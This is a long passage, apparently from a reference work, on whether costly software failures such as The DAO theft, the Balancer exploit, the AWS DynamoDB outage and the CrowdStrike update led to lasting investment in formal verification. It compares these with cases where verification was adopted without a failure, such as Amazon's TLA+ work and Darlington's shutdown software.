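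The repair is to set the caller's balance to 0 before paying, so that a repeated request pays nothing. A short proof covers any number of such requests. Let b be the caller's balance, S the sum of all other balances and H the ether held. The rule is that the balances total no more than the ether held, so S + b ≤ H at the start. After the contract sets the caller's balance to 0, the balances total S. After it pays, it holds H − b, which is at least S. The rule therefore holds whenever outside code runs, and every nested request starts with the rule true. If the contract pays first, it holds H − b while the balances still total S + b, which breaks the rule unless the contract had at least b ether to spare.

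Phil Daian of Cornell University reconstructed the theft within a day or so. *Analysis of the DAO exploit* (Daian, 2016) traced it to a function that let an investor split off into a new fund, known as a child DAO. The function moved the investor's share of the ether, paid any reward owed, and only then erased the investor's tokens. The thief's program started the split again each time a reward payment arrived, and each new split moved the same amount. It also passed its tokens to a second account before the contract could erase them, so it could repeat the whole procedure.

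This type of flaw was already well known, according to *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016), published on Hacking Distributed, a blog by Cornell researchers who had called for a moratorium on The DAO. According to WithSecure Labs (2016), The DAO's developers knew of the vulnerability by 12 June, but one of its creators wrote that the fund was not at risk. The developers had drafted a new version that updated the reward record before paying, but could not install it in the running contract. Daian found that this version would also have been vulnerable, because the split function still erased the tokens last. He thought reviewers had missed the danger because they tend to read one function at a time and assume that calling a safe function is safe. A proof that the whole contract keeps its balances within its funds would not rely on that assumption.

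### How Ethereum's users reversed the theft

The dollar value of the stolen ether depends on when it is measured. Finextra's *DAO hack sparks crypto currency panic* reported that ether fell from $21 to $15 within hours, which cut the value of the 3.6 million stolen ether from about $76 million to $54 million. WithSecure Labs put the loss at $53 million, and *Making Smart Contracts Smarter*, by Luu, Chu and colleagues, put it at $60 million.

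Luu and colleagues also wrote that nobody can patch a faulty smart contract without reversing the blockchain, which they called a formidable task. Ethereum's users did something close to a reversal, and they had time to do it because the child DAO's rules stopped the thief from withdrawing anything for at least 27 days. Meanwhile, friendly hackers used the same flaw to move the remaining ether to safety, as Hacking Distributed (2016) reported on 28 June.

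The developers' first plan was a soft fork, a rule change that would make the network reject any transaction taking ether out of The DAO or its offshoots. On the day of the Hacking Distributed report, Lange (2016) warned in *Security Alert* that the change would let attackers run code on the network without paying for it, which could slow down everyone else. The developers dropped the plan, and on 20 July they carried out a hard fork, a change that older versions of the software reject. It moved the ether to a new contract from which investors could reclaim it. The Ethereum Foundation's *To fork or not to fork* (2016) explained that a vote among ether holders would decide whether the most widely used Ethereum software supported the fork by default. Some users objected that a community should not overrule a contract's code, and they kept the old ledger, on which the theft was not reversed,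 running as Ethereum Classic.

Blockchain losses can therefore sometimes be recovered, but The DAO was an unusual case because the thief's ether was stuck for weeks, the loss was large enough to concern the whole network, and enough users accepted a split in their currency. Berachain, a smaller blockchain, also used a hard fork after the Balancer theft. Its operators halted the network and recovered $12.86 million, according to *Balancer* on Rekt, a site that chronicles cryptocurrency thefts. Most victims cannot count on such a rescue. Even for The DAO, the fork only returned the money, and the contract, like Intel's chips, could not be repaired.

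### Work already under way, and work that followed

CoinDesk's *Smart Contract Analyzer to Debut at Ethereum Conference* (September 2016) reported that Luu's team had developed a checking tool called Oyente in the wake of the theft. The team's own paper suggests that the work began earlier. The team tested Oyente on 19,366 contracts, the latest of which date from early May, about six weeks before the theft. An apparently earlier version of the abstract, also by Luu and colleagues, reports that Oyente flagged 8,519 of them and does not mention The DAO. The published version gives the number as 8,833 and adds that the tool detects The DAO's bug. The theft seems to have given the team a better example for a tool it had already built.

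Oyente runs a contract with variables in place of actual inputs, much as Intel's symbolic simulation does with circuits. When the contract sends ether to another program, Oyente uses a solver to check whether the conditions that led to the payment would still hold if the recipient called again at that moment. In the example above, the condition that Mallory's balance is 10 still holds, so Oyente flags the contract. If the contract sets the balance to 0 before paying, the condition fails. A flag means only that there may be a bug, and a lack of flags doesn't prove a contract correct, because Oyente looks for just four kinds of problem.

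Christian Reitwiessner, who created Solidity, the main language for Ethereum contracts, had also started work on formal verification before the theft. Rizzo (2016), in *In Formal Verification Push, Ethereum Seeks Smart Contract Certainty*, dated the first prototypes by Reitwiessner's team to October 2015. The prototypes translated contracts into the input language of Why3, a toolkit for proving programs correct. *Formal Verification of Smart Contracts*, a set of slides from later in 2016, applies the method to a contract that transfers tokens between accounts. After the program subtracts a payment from the sender's balance, the user states that all balances add up to the original total minus the payment, and that the recipient's balance is no larger than that sum. Adding the payment to the recipient's balance therefore gives at most the original total, which cannot overflow if that total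 is below 2^256. The balances then add up to the original total again.

The clearest link between the theft and later spending is Buterin's announcement on the day of the theft. *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (Buterin, 2016) described tools that make it easier to write safe contracts as prime candidates for three grant programmes. It named formal verification, along with debuggers, programming environments and symbolic execution, the method Oyente uses. Buterin had a say in Ethereum's priorities and wrote before hindsight could shape his account, so this is better evidence than exists for Intel. But he did not single out formal verification, and he also suggested the cheaper precaution of keeping most contracts below about $10 million until the tools improved.

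Reitwiessner cited The DAO as his prominent example when he argued for formal verification in a July talk, *Formal Verification of Smart Contracts* (Reitwiessner, 2016). On 1 September he announced in *Dev Update* (Reitwiessner, 2016) that Yoichi Hirai was joining the Ethereum project as a formal verification engineer. Hirai had already written proofs about Ethereum in his spare time. He thought such a job made sense only in the rare situations where the target follows short, simple rules, carries a lot of value and is hard to get right, and, "maybe", people know that getting it right matters. He told a conference later that month that Ethereum's rules took up 32 pages, whereas in earlier jobs he had sometimes lacked even the source code.

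The theft can explain only the last of Hirai's conditions. The others were true of Ethereum anyway, so some verification would probably have happened even without The DAO. But the theft gave Ethereum's developers a reason to act quickly. Although they had not written The DAO, the fall in the price of ether hurt everyone who held it.

### From a model of the machine to commercial provers

Engineers need an exact definition of what each instruction does before they can prove anything about a contract. Ethereum runs contracts on its virtual machine, a program that every participating computer executes in the same way. In 2017 Hirai published a model of this machine for theorem provers and used it to prove safety properties of contracts. *Formal Verification of Smart Contracts* (Bhargavan, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2017), a short paper first presented in 2016, proposed translating contracts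 into F*, a programming language with a built-in proof system, and cited The DAO as an illustration of the risk. KEVM, a complete mathematical definition of the virtual machine, followed in 2018, and researchers still refer to it, for example in *Decoupling Reentrancy Protection from Smart Contract Implementation Logic* (2026).

Academic papers of the time often open with the cost of such failures. Miller, Cai and Jha, in *Smart Contracts and Opportunities for Formal Methods*, note that bugs have caused financial losses and that contracts attract hackers. *Formal Design Implementation and Verification of Blockchain Languages* (2018) blames many of the expensive thefts on weak languages and virtual machines. It argues that new blockchain languages appear too quickly for engineers to wait years before defining a language mathematically. These introductions are weak evidence of why anyone paid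 for the work, but they are consistent with Buterin's appeal.

The Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit that supports Ethereum's development, also paid for a proof before a failure occurred. In 2020 it was preparing a contract to collect deposits from people who wanted to help run the network under a new system. Nobody would be able to change the contract after launch, and it has since taken in tens of millions of ether. The contract uses an algorithm that nobody had proved correct to keep a compact summary of all deposits, updated as each new one arrives. Engineers at Runtime Verification, a company with roots in the group behind KEVM, proved that the compiled code maintains this summary correctly. Because they worked on the compiled code, their proof did not depend on the compiler. In the process they found several serious problems, some caused by hidden bugs in the compiler.

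The best-known commercial prover comes from Certora, which Mooly Sagiv, a computer scientist at Tel Aviv University, founded with colleagues in 2018. Earlier that year Sagiv, Shelly Grossman and others had published a paper that used The DAO as its main example. They proposed a general test for reentrancy, which a contract passes if every run with nested calls ends in the same state as some run without them. Mallory's contract fails because nested calls give her 30 ether, while separate calls can never give her more than 10. The test needs no specification of what the contract is for. Certora's prover is more general. An engineer writes rules for a contract, and the tool turns the compiled code and the rules into logical formulas and searches for a counterexample.

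Since 2024 the Foundation has also funded proofs for software that lets computers check a block of Ethereum transactions without rerunning them. According to Value the Markets' *Remembering The DAO Hack*, investors never claimed about 75,000 of the ether that the hard fork made available. In early 2026 that ether became TheDAO Security Fund, worth nearly $220 million at its start, more than the whole DAO was worth in June 2016. The fund supports security work on Ethereum in general, so only part of it, if any, will pay for proofs.

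### How far proof has spread

This case meets the definition of lasting verification investment because the tools, companies and routine proofs still existed about ten years after the theft. It is much less clear how many large contracts have been verified. Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) says the company routinely proves that rounding favours the protocol, and names Kamino Lending, EulerEarn and Solana's Stake Pool as examples, but this is a vendor's list of its own work, not a count. Calling a contract "formally verified" also means little without a list of the properties proved.

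Reentrancy has remained a problem since The DAO. *Tridirectional Discriminating-Power Formal Verification of Smart Contract Reentrancy Defense* (2026) attributes more than $500 million in losses to it, including about $25 million from Lendf.Me in 2020 and $80 million from Fei and Rari Capital in 2022. The standard defence is a lock, which the contract sets when a function starts and releases when it ends, so that a nested call fails. According to the paper, nobody had previously produced a machine-checked proof of this defence in the source code of a contract in actual use. Researchers have an incentive to claim that they were first, but if the claim is roughly right, the standard defence still lacked such a proof ten years after the theft.

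The investment may have lasted because the thefts continued. Intel had one recall, whereas people search smart contracts for flaws every day. This fits Hoare's remark that hackers did more than accidents to interest the software industry in verification. Proof can prevent only some of the losses, however. *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, lists stolen private keys and faulty access controls among the main causes of the largest thefts of 2021. A proof about a contract's arithmetic does not stop a thief who has the owner's key. Rounding errors became a common target only around 2023, when a thief used one to empty the lending service Hundred Finance.

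### What Balancer's proofs covered

In 2016 Grant Passmore, whose company sold a verification tool for smart contracts, told Rizzo that a tool could check for The DAO's problem, "but you have to know what to look for". Balancer illustrates his point.

Balancer lets people trade tokens held in shared pools, and each pool's owners hold shares in it. When a trader asks for a certain amount of one token, the contract converts that amount into a common unit and calculates how much of another token the trader must pay. The conversion rounded down when it should have rounded up. Suppose a token is worth 1.05 common units and a trader asks for 17 of its smallest pieces. They are worth 17.85 units, but the contract treats them as worth 17 and charges about 5% too little. For a trade of 17 billion pieces, the error is still less than one unit, which is negligible. A comment in the code described the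 expected effect as minimal. Balancer's developers, like Ariane's, had considered the risk and judged it harmless under normal conditions.

The attackers created abnormal conditions by shrinking a pool until its balances were tiny, then making many small trades in a single transaction, each slightly underpriced. This lowered the calculated value of the pool's shares. Because Balancer let them owe shares during the transaction, they could then settle that debt at the lower price and keep the difference.

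Certora had reviewed these pools in 2022 and proved that users' shares never add up to more than the total number of shares, and that nobody can create new shares unless the pool's assets increase. Both properties can remain true while a thief empties the pool. If 1,000 shares represent assets worth $1,000 and a series of underpriced trades removes $900, there are still 1,000 shares and nobody has created any new ones. Checking the rule that The DAO broke would not have caught this either. Each share is a claim on a fraction of the pool, so when the pool loses money, each share is worth less and the records still balance.

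Certora later named two missing properties that would have exposed the error. One is that swapping a token for another and back must never leave a trader with more than they started with. The other is that no user's action may lower the value of a share, which in the example falls from $1 to 10 cents. Even with these properties, the 2022 proofs might have missed the error. To keep the proofs manageable, Certora had replaced the pool's mathematical functions with simplified versions, which it says can hide small rounding errors that accumulate.

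The security company Trail of Bits found a similar rounding problem in a different type of Balancer pool in 2021, but could not tell whether it was exploitable and recorded its severity as undetermined. Its 2022 review of the affected pools did not cover the shared mathematical library. OpenZeppelin, another security company, had finished its audits before the vulnerable code existed, according to Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), who work there. All three companies had reason to show that the error lay outside their assignment. Certora's account is the most useful because the company admits which rules its engineers did not write.

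Estimates of the loss vary with what they include. Rekt cites a widely reported total of $128 million but could confirm only about $111 million. BlockSec's *Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) puts the loss at more than $125 million across Balancer and copies of its code on other blockchains, with about $45 million reportedly recovered.

After the theft, Trail of Bits recommended that developers document their rounding rules and test them with fuzzing, which runs a program on large numbers of machine-generated inputs. It called fuzzing the most effective technique for this purpose and formal verification a way to gain further guarantees. The company makes fuzzing tools, so it has an interest in this ranking, but it also recommended monitoring and limits on the losses from a single exploit.

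Version 3 of Balancer, which Certora had helped to design before the theft, did not have the flaw. Its designers simplified the pools and made the direction of rounding explicit in every calculation. Certora also proved that a trader cannot profit by swapping back and forth, but only for a simplified model of the pools, because the central contract was too complex for the prover to handle in full. Balancer relies on tests and manual review for the rest.

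## Verification without a failure, and a failure without verification

Intel and the developers of Ethereum each expanded their use of formal verification after a costly failure. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing division, began using formal methods in 2011, and its engineers do not give a failure as the reason. Around 1990 Canada's nuclear regulator would not license the Darlington station in Ontario until engineers had checked its shutdown software mathematically, although nothing had gone wrong there. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, and the company responded with measures other than formal verification.

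### Why Amazon's engineers tried TLA+

AWS stores other companies' data on many machines, any of which can fail, so it keeps several copies. The software that keeps the copies consistent has to handle crashes, delays and lost messages in any order. *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath et al., 2014) traces the company's interest in formal methods to Chris Newcombe's dissatisfaction with systems he had designed and reviewed, which were successful but still had bugs. The systems could detect many errors and recover from them, but no recovery mechanism can bring back customers' data once a bug has destroyed it.

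Newcombe did not consider formal methods at first because he shared the common view that they suited only tiny problems. He changed his mind when he read that Pamela Zave had used Alloy, which the Seattle hospital also used, to find serious bugs in a well-known distributed system designed at MIT. Alloy could not describe some of the data structures AWS needed, so he looked for something similar and found TLA+ in the appendix of a research paper. Leslie Lamport, who created TLA+, had also designed Paxos, a widely used method for getting unreliable computers to agree.

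His colleagues had little time for a new method until Tim Rath wanted more certainty about DynamoDB, a database Amazon launched in January 2012. Rath had designed the part that copies data between data centres. He had already tested it heavily and written informal proofs.

Neither the 2014 report nor the version published in 2015, *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, gives an outage as the reason for adopting formal methods, though one may still have mattered. In April 2011 AWS had a long storage outage in which some customers permanently lost data, and Newcombe's worry about destroyed data would fit that event. Huisman and colleagues give contractual obligations as the reason, but the engineers mention only "interface contracts", meaning what a service is guaranteed to do for the programs that use it. The engineers' account is better evidence because they started the work and wrote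 about it within a few years. By their account, an organisation can adopt formal methods without a disaster, although ordinary bugs still gave Newcombe a reason to consider them.

### Bugs that had passed every review

An engineer using TLA+ describes a design as a set of possible states and the steps that lead from one to the next, including crashes, network errors and operator mistakes. The engineer also states what must always be true, for example that the system never loses data it has confirmed as saved. A model checker called TLC then searches every order in which the steps can happen.

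Rath learned the language and described DynamoDB's replication system in it within a couple of weeks. He ran the checker on ten machines with eight processor cores each, and it found a sequence of failures and recoveries that could lose data. The shortest such sequence had 35 steps. Design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed it, and Rath was convinced that more of the same work would not have found it.

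The 2014 report lists results for six components. Some engineers wrote their models in PlusCal, a companion language that looks more like ordinary code.

| Component | Lines in the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| S3 file storage: network algorithm | 804 | 2 bugs, and more in proposed optimisations |
| S3 file storage: moving data in the background | 645 | 1 bug, and another in the first proposed fix |
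| DynamoDB: copying data and tracking members | 939 | 3 bugs, some needing 35 steps |
| EBS disk storage: volume management | 102 | 3 bugs |
| Lock manager: data structure | 223 | No bugs found, but one missed |
| Lock manager: copying and reconfiguration | 318 | 1 bug, and a faster design verified |

The bug in S3's background process surfaced only after months of testing. Once an engineer had written the model, TLC found the bug in seconds, then showed that the fix his team had already reviewed did not work.

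The lock manager stops two programs from changing the same thing at once. Its engineers missed a bug because they had checked only safety properties, which define what the system must never do. The bug violated a liveness property, which defines what the system must eventually do, such as answer every request. A system that stops answering altogether can pass every safety check because it never gives a wrong answer.

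These results come from people who promoted the method inside Amazon, but they also reported its limits. When colleagues asked how they knew that the running code matched the verified design, they answered that they did not. They also had no practical way to predict feedback loops, in which a short delay makes customers' programs repeat their requests and the extra requests cause longer delays.

Newcombe's group presented TLA+ to other engineers as "Debugging Designs" and at first avoided the words "formal", "verification" and "proof". By 2014 seven teams had used TLA+ on ten large systems. Managers were setting aside time for it in their annual plans, although no regulator or court had asked them to.

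### Amazon's methods in 2025

A decade later, *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (Brooker and Desai) described a much wider range of methods. Many engineers had found TLA+ too mathematical, so since 2019 AWS has developed P, a language for describing systems as communicating state machines. Teams working on S3, DynamoDB and other major services use it. AWS also still uses TLA+. It reported finding more than 100 TLA+ models in its code (AWS, 2023) and later listed databases, computing and storage among the areas where TLA+ was used (AWS, 2024).

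Amazon has also moved from checking designs to proving programs. It wrote a version of Cedar, a language for setting access permissions, in the verification language Dafny and proved several security properties of that version. It then tested the faster version that customers use against the proved one. Engineers used Kani to prove properties of Firecracker, the software that separates customers' virtual machines from the computer they run on. In both cases a mistake could expose one customer's data to another, and Brooker and Desai consider preventing that worth the extra expense of a proof.

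Fear of failure is only part of their argument. Verification also lets engineers make risky changes because they can check them first. Model checking helped the Aurora database team find a way to confirm transactions with one and a half network round trips instead of two. A theorem prover showed that a faster version of a common encryption routine was still correct, and the new version could raise throughput by up to 94%. Rod Chapman of AWS gave another commercial reason in a statement for the survey by ter Beek and colleagues, saying that automated reasoning builds customers' trust because it covers every user and configuration.

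Amazon's verification work has continued for about fourteen years, long enough to count as a lasting investment. It also suggests that a company might keep investing even without a disaster, because managers can see benefits such as faster databases and cheaper encryption.

### The outage of October 2025

On 19 October 2025, shortly before midnight Pacific time, DynamoDB became unreachable in Amazon's Northern Virginia region, and other services were affected until the following afternoon. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to a race condition in the software that manages DynamoDB's entries in the domain name system, which translates names into numerical machine addresses.

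One program regularly writes a new plan of which addresses to use. Three copies of another program, the enactor, install these plans, so that the work continues if one copy fails. Suppose an enactor starts to install plan 110. It checks that 110 is newer than the plan in use, but then has to wait repeatedly while the other copies work. Meanwhile, a second enactor installs plan 145 and starts deleting much older plans. The slow enactor, relying on its outdated check, then replaces plan 145 with plan 110. The second enactor deletes plan 110 because it is so old, which leaves DynamoDB's name with no addresses. The software could not then install a newer plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

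A model checker can find this sequence if someone has specified that the plan in use must always exist. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) models the same race. An outsider built the model within weeks of the outage, starting from an earlier one by Waqas Younas, but outsiders already knew where to look for the flaw.

The changes AWS announced in its summary included fixing the race, adding protection against incorrect plans, limiting how much capacity an automatic response can remove, and testing recovery more thoroughly, but not using formal methods. Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team gave more detail in a conference talk, and Kazuya published an automatic transcript of it in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Howard said that Amazon had formal models of many other parts of DynamoDB but none of this system. After the outage, his team built one in TLA+ to check the repair, and by 22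 October the team had fixed and validated the code.

The new model showed that the original design was correct. Later code changes introduced the race, so a model written at the start would not necessarily have prevented the outage. Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) gives the same account of the talk. Howard's team used Amazon's AI assistant, Q, to compare the model with the code that had been running. Some of the differences it found were deliberate simplifications in the model, but others had led to the race. This comparison is less certain than a proof because the assistant might overlook a difference.

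The outage therefore did lead Amazon to use formal methods on a system it had not modelled before. Amazon could do this in two days because it already had the tools and experience, as Intel did after Spectre. It is uncertain whether the team will keep the new model up to date.

A perfect model of the address software would have prevented the trigger, but most of the disruption came from what followed. Engineers restored DynamoDB's addresses in under three hours. By then the system that manages Amazon's physical servers had lost contact with many of them. It tried to reconnect to so many at once that the attempts expired before they finished, and retrying added to the backlog. This is close to the kind of feedback loop Newcombe and colleagues had said they could not model.

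### Darlington's shutdown software

Ontario Hydro, the utility that built the Darlington nuclear station, had much less choice about verifying its software than Amazon, whose managers could have refused to pay for TLA+. A nuclear station needs shutdown systems that stop the reactor when a measurement such as pressure or neutron power leaves its safe range. Darlington relied on software for this more than earlier Canadian stations did, and the regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, was not satisfied that ordinary testing and review had shown the software to be safe.

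David Parnas, a computer scientist who advised the regulator, proposed a method based on tables. One group of engineers rewrote the requirements as tables that gave the correct output for every combination of conditions. Another worked from the code and wrote tables of what each part of the program did. A third compared the two sets, and auditors checked the work.

For example, suppose the reactor is required to shut down when a reading is 100 or more, but the program shuts it down only when the reading is above 100. The two tables agree on every reading except 100. A tester who tried 90 and 110 would miss the error, but an engineer comparing the rows would see that one has "at least" where the other has "more than". The engineers made these comparisons by hand, so the result depended on their care in a way that a machine-checked proof does not, but the comparisons still covered every case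 in the tables.

The work occupied several teams for months while the station waited for its licence. The regulator accepted the software in 1990 but wanted it redesigned to be easier to maintain. The investment continued after the licensing dispute ended. During the 1990s the nuclear engineers wrote standards based on this experience and redesigned the software, again using tables, with a theorem prover for some of the comparisons.

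Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, which made the Therac-25, also designed Darlington's reactors. After the Therac-25 killed patients, regulators accepted interlocks and better documentation. Darlington had harmed nobody, yet its regulator insisted on a mathematical inspection. The possible consequences of a nuclear accident explain part of the difference. Timing probably mattered too, because the nuclear regulator could withhold permission before the station opened. Signalling authorities had similar power over new railway systems. Darlington is therefore further evidence that formal verification can be adopted without an accident, although fear of one clearly influenced the regulator.

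### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors computers for signs of an attack. On Windows it ran partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where one program's error can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike regularly sent Falcon small files with new rules about what to look for. One type of rule could refer to 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. This caused no trouble for months because no rule tested the twenty-first.

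On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike released a file with a rule that used a 21st input, but its Falcon software supplied only 20. Falcon tried to read a value beyond the end of its list, and Windows crashed, often again at every restart. A checking program should have rejected the file, but it also assumed that there were 21 inputs, so it shared the mistake it was meant to catch, as the Pentium's self-test had.

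CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes and acknowledged its error the same day. On 6 August it published an analysis that identified the missing input. The repair was simple, but on many machines someone had to delete the file by hand, so some companies took days to recover.

Microsoft estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Parametrix, which sells insurance against such outages, used a model to estimate that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion, more than eleven times Intel's charge for the Pentium. Delta Air Lines put its own loss at about $500 million and sued CrowdStrike, which disputed its responsibility for much of that sum and argued that their contract limited what it owed. Customers bore most of the cost of CrowdStrike's defect.

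CrowdStrike did not include formal proof among the remedies in its August analysis. The company made Falcon check that an input exists before reading it, corrected the checking program and added tests. It began releasing rule files in stages, so that a bad one would reach a small group first, and gave customers more control over when they received them. It also hired two outside companies to review the code and its quality controls. Microsoft later began work on letting security products run outside the kernel, and on a way to remotely repair machines that cannot start.

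A proof that no rule file can make Falcon read outside its list could have ruled out this error. Interval analysis would have flagged that the input number could reach 21 when the list had only 20 entries. But a single bounds check at runtime also prevents the bad read, and staged release, like the Therac-25's interlocks, limits the damage from other errors too. CrowdStrike had good reasons to adopt these measures first.

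This case shows that a very costly failure with one identifiable defect and one responsible company is not enough to bring about formal verification, at least within the first weeks, when the company chose its remedies. CrowdStrike could still adopt it, and nobody can apply the ten-year test until 2034. Intel adopted formal verification after its recall, but unlike CrowdStrike, it could not fix its product by sending out a new file.

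## What the cases have in common

Six of the eight cases ended in lasting investment in verification. The Therac-25 did not, and CrowdStrike's failure is too recent to judge. The table compares the cases on features that might explain the difference. The scores are this reference's judgement, and several could reasonably be reversed.

In railway signalling, the worst accident and the proofs happened in different countries, so the table uses the Paris systems, which no accident prompted. It leaves out the collision at Clapham Junction, which led to better testing but not to proof.

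| Case | Cost, and who paid | Time to find the cause | Irreversible harm | Unrepairable product | Property could be written precisely | Usable tool | Who could compel change | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium, 1994 | $475 million; Intel | Weeks after the first public report | No | Yes | Yes | University prototypes | No authority; large customers | Routine proof |
| Ariane 5, 1996 | About $370 million; probably public space agencies | Under seven weeks | Yes | No | Yes | Theory only | The space agencies | Commercial analyser in use |
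| Therac-25, 1985–87 | Three deaths; patients | Ten months for one fault, twenty for the other | Yes | No | Yes | No | Regulators, after sale | Process rules, no proof |
| Paris signalling, 1989 | No triggering failure | – | Feared | No | Yes | Method still in development | Operator and safety authorities, before opening | Routine proof |
| The DAO, 2016 | $53–76 million; investors, mostly repaid | About a day | No | Yes | Yes | Prototypes | Nobody | Commercial provers, routine proof |
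| Amazon, from 2011 | No triggering failure | – | Feared | No | Yes | Yes | Its own managers | Wider use |
| Darlington, 1990 | Months of work before licensing; the utility | – | Feared | No | Yes | Tables compared by hand | Regulator, before licensing | Standards and redesigned software |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | About $5.4 billion; mostly customers | Same day | Little | No | Yes | Yes | No authority; customers | Unknown until 2034 |

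Some of the losses are uncertain. Bernardi and colleagues put the CrowdStrike loss at $8 billion. They also count at least six deaths from the Therac-25, but two of the six overdosed patients survived. Using their figures would not change any of the scores.

### The size of the loss and who bore it

The size of a loss explains little about which organizations adopted formal methods. Amazon and the Paris railways adopted them without any large loss. Intel, according to McLellan's second-hand account, began proving properties of its floating-point unit within about two years. CrowdStrike's customers lost perhaps eleven times as much as Intel did, but the remedies CrowdStrike published within three weeks did not include proof, though it may have started using proof since then without announcing it.

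Who bore the losses is a better predictor of adoption. Intel bore the full cost of the Pentium flaw, whereas CrowdStrike argued that its contract with Delta limited what it owed. The Therac-25 harmed patients, and other makers of radiotherapy machines lost nothing. However, comparing Intel with CrowdStrike cannot isolate the effect of who bore the losses, because the two companies also differed in how easily they could repair their products.

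AMD lost nothing in 1994 but still proved its next processor's division correct, which makes it harder to fit with the other cases. Russinoff's *Formal Verification of Floating-Point RTL at AMD Using the ACL2 Theorem Prover* describes applying the same theorem prover to the floating-point units of a series of AMD's commercial chips. AMD had seen from Intel's losses what a similar bug would cost it. Ethereum's developers also had a future loss to avoid after the theft from The DAO, because another theft could lower the price of ether again. Expecting to pay for the next failure therefore fits the cases better than having paid for the last one.

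### How quickly people found the cause

The Ariane inquiry explained the loss in under seven weeks, while the Therac-25's faults took at least ten months to find. This delay does not explain the different outcomes, because the Therac-25's manufacturer and regulators still did not turn to formal proof once they understood both faults.

Responsibility was clearer for the Therac-25, which one company had designed and programmed, than for Ariane, where several partners shared it. If lasting investment required a single responsible party, the Therac-25 case should have been more likely to lead to it. In the CrowdStrike case, the defect and the company responsible were both clear on the first day, and CrowdStrike still chose remedies other than formal verification.

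In the three cases where a failure preceded lasting investment, people identified the defect within weeks of the failure becoming public. Engineers cannot specify a property until they know what went wrong, so finding the defect quickly may help, but it is not enough.

### Deaths and products that nobody could correct

Irreversible harm is a poor predictor of adoption. The Therac-25 and Clapham Junction accidents killed people and did not lead to proof, while the Pentium bug did, though it injured nobody. Fear of irreversible harm seems to be a better predictor, since it was present in Paris, at Darlington and at Amazon, whose engineers worried about destroying customers' data, but it is too easy to find after the fact. Almost any maker of dangerous equipment, including the Therac-25's manufacturer, could claim to have had it.

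Whether a product could be repaired is a better predictor of lasting investment. The Pentium and The DAO's contract were the only two in the table that nobody could correct after release, and both failures led to lasting investment. The Therac-25's maker, by contrast, could add interlocks to eleven machines. Ariane 5 is the exception, because engineers could change the software before the next launch, but the accident still led to PolySpace.

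Repairability also doesn't explain why the work continued. Intel kept proving more of its arithmetic correct even after it could fix some errors with new microcode. By then it had engineers and reusable proofs, so each new proof took less work.

### Precise properties and ready tools

In all eight cases, engineers could write down the property that was violated or that they wanted to protect. Because every case shares this feature, it cannot explain their different outcomes, although it may be a necessary condition for adoption. The pattern may also come from the choice of cases, since advocates of proof naturally prefer failures whose missing property they can name.

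The property is also much easier to name after a failure. A stricter test is whether someone had written it down beforehand. The Pentium passes because a 1985 standard defined correct division. The Therac-25 fails because its manufacturer had almost no written specification of the software. Ariane 5 also fails, because the project had left the new rocket's trajectory out of the requirements, so this test does not separate the cases cleanly either.

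Ready-made tools were neither necessary nor sufficient for adopting formal verification. CrowdStrike had better tools available than any other organization covered here. Darlington's engineers compared their tables by hand, and Intel had to develop much of its own method. *Proof Engineering in the Large*, by Kaivola and Kohatsu, describes combining human-guided theorem proving with automatic model checking of the low-level steps for the Pentium 4's division unit.

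Better tools and experience do reduce the work of verification. Rockwell Collins, an American avionics company not in the table, measured the reduction. In *Lessons From Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods*, Steven Miller describes a trial there in 1993 and 1994, before the Pentium bug became public. Engineers proved eleven instructions of the AAMP5 processor correct in a project that took about 3,390 hours, or 308 per instruction. On the next design, the AAMP-FV, they proved 57 instructions at about 38 hours each.

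The eightfold drop overstates the improvement. The AAMP5 figure attributes all the specification work to eleven instructions, although the team had specified 108. The AAMP-FV was also a simpler chip, designed to be easy to verify. But the team did reuse earlier proof strategies, and the chip's designers had learned to write the specifications themselves.

On a later project, Rockwell Collins developed software that decides which information appears on each cockpit display. Its engineers checked 563 properties with a model checker and corrected 98 errors in early versions. The company automated the translation from design to model so that it took minutes, and the developers then checked their own properties after every change.

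Miller, who worked for the company, does not attribute any of these projects to a failure. NASA paid for the early trials and the US Air Force for a later one. Another of the company's processors needed approval from the National Security Agency to handle unclassified and top-secret data at the same time. The agency approved it in 2005, largely because of a formal proof.

### Authorities that could refuse permission

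Legal power over a company is not enough to make it adopt formal verification. The US Food and Drug Administration had more legal power over the Therac-25's manufacturer than anyone had over Intel, but it asked for documents and safeguards instead of proof.

The authorities at Darlington and in Paris could refuse permission before the system entered service, whereas the Therac-25's regulators were dealing with a machine that hospitals already relied on. They needed a remedy within months, and adding interlocks was faster than proving the software correct.

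An authority can demand proof without an accident in its own field. *Shelves of Technical Books*, a set of reading notes on the history of computer proof, lists a British interim defence standard that required proof for the most safety-critical systems in 1991, three years before the Pentium bug became public. But no authority compelled Intel, Amazon or Ethereum's developers to use proof, so a demand from a regulator or customer is only one reason for adopting it.

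### Why some crises change policy

Political scientists have studied a similar question about governments. In 1984, John Kingdon introduced the term "focusing event" for a crisis that pushes a problem onto the political agenda. Thomas Birkland made the idea easier to test in 1997. He defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden, relatively rare, and either harmful or a sign of possible future harm (quoted in DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, *During Disaster*, 2021). The harm falls on a particular area or community, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at almost the same time.

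CrowdStrike fits this definition well, because people around the world saw computers fail on the same morning. The Therac-25 fits it badly, because the overdoses happened over nineteen months at four clinics, and staff at some of them were told there had been no similar cases. The definition may therefore explain why the Therac-25 attracted little attention at first, but it does not explain which remedy people choose once they are paying attention.

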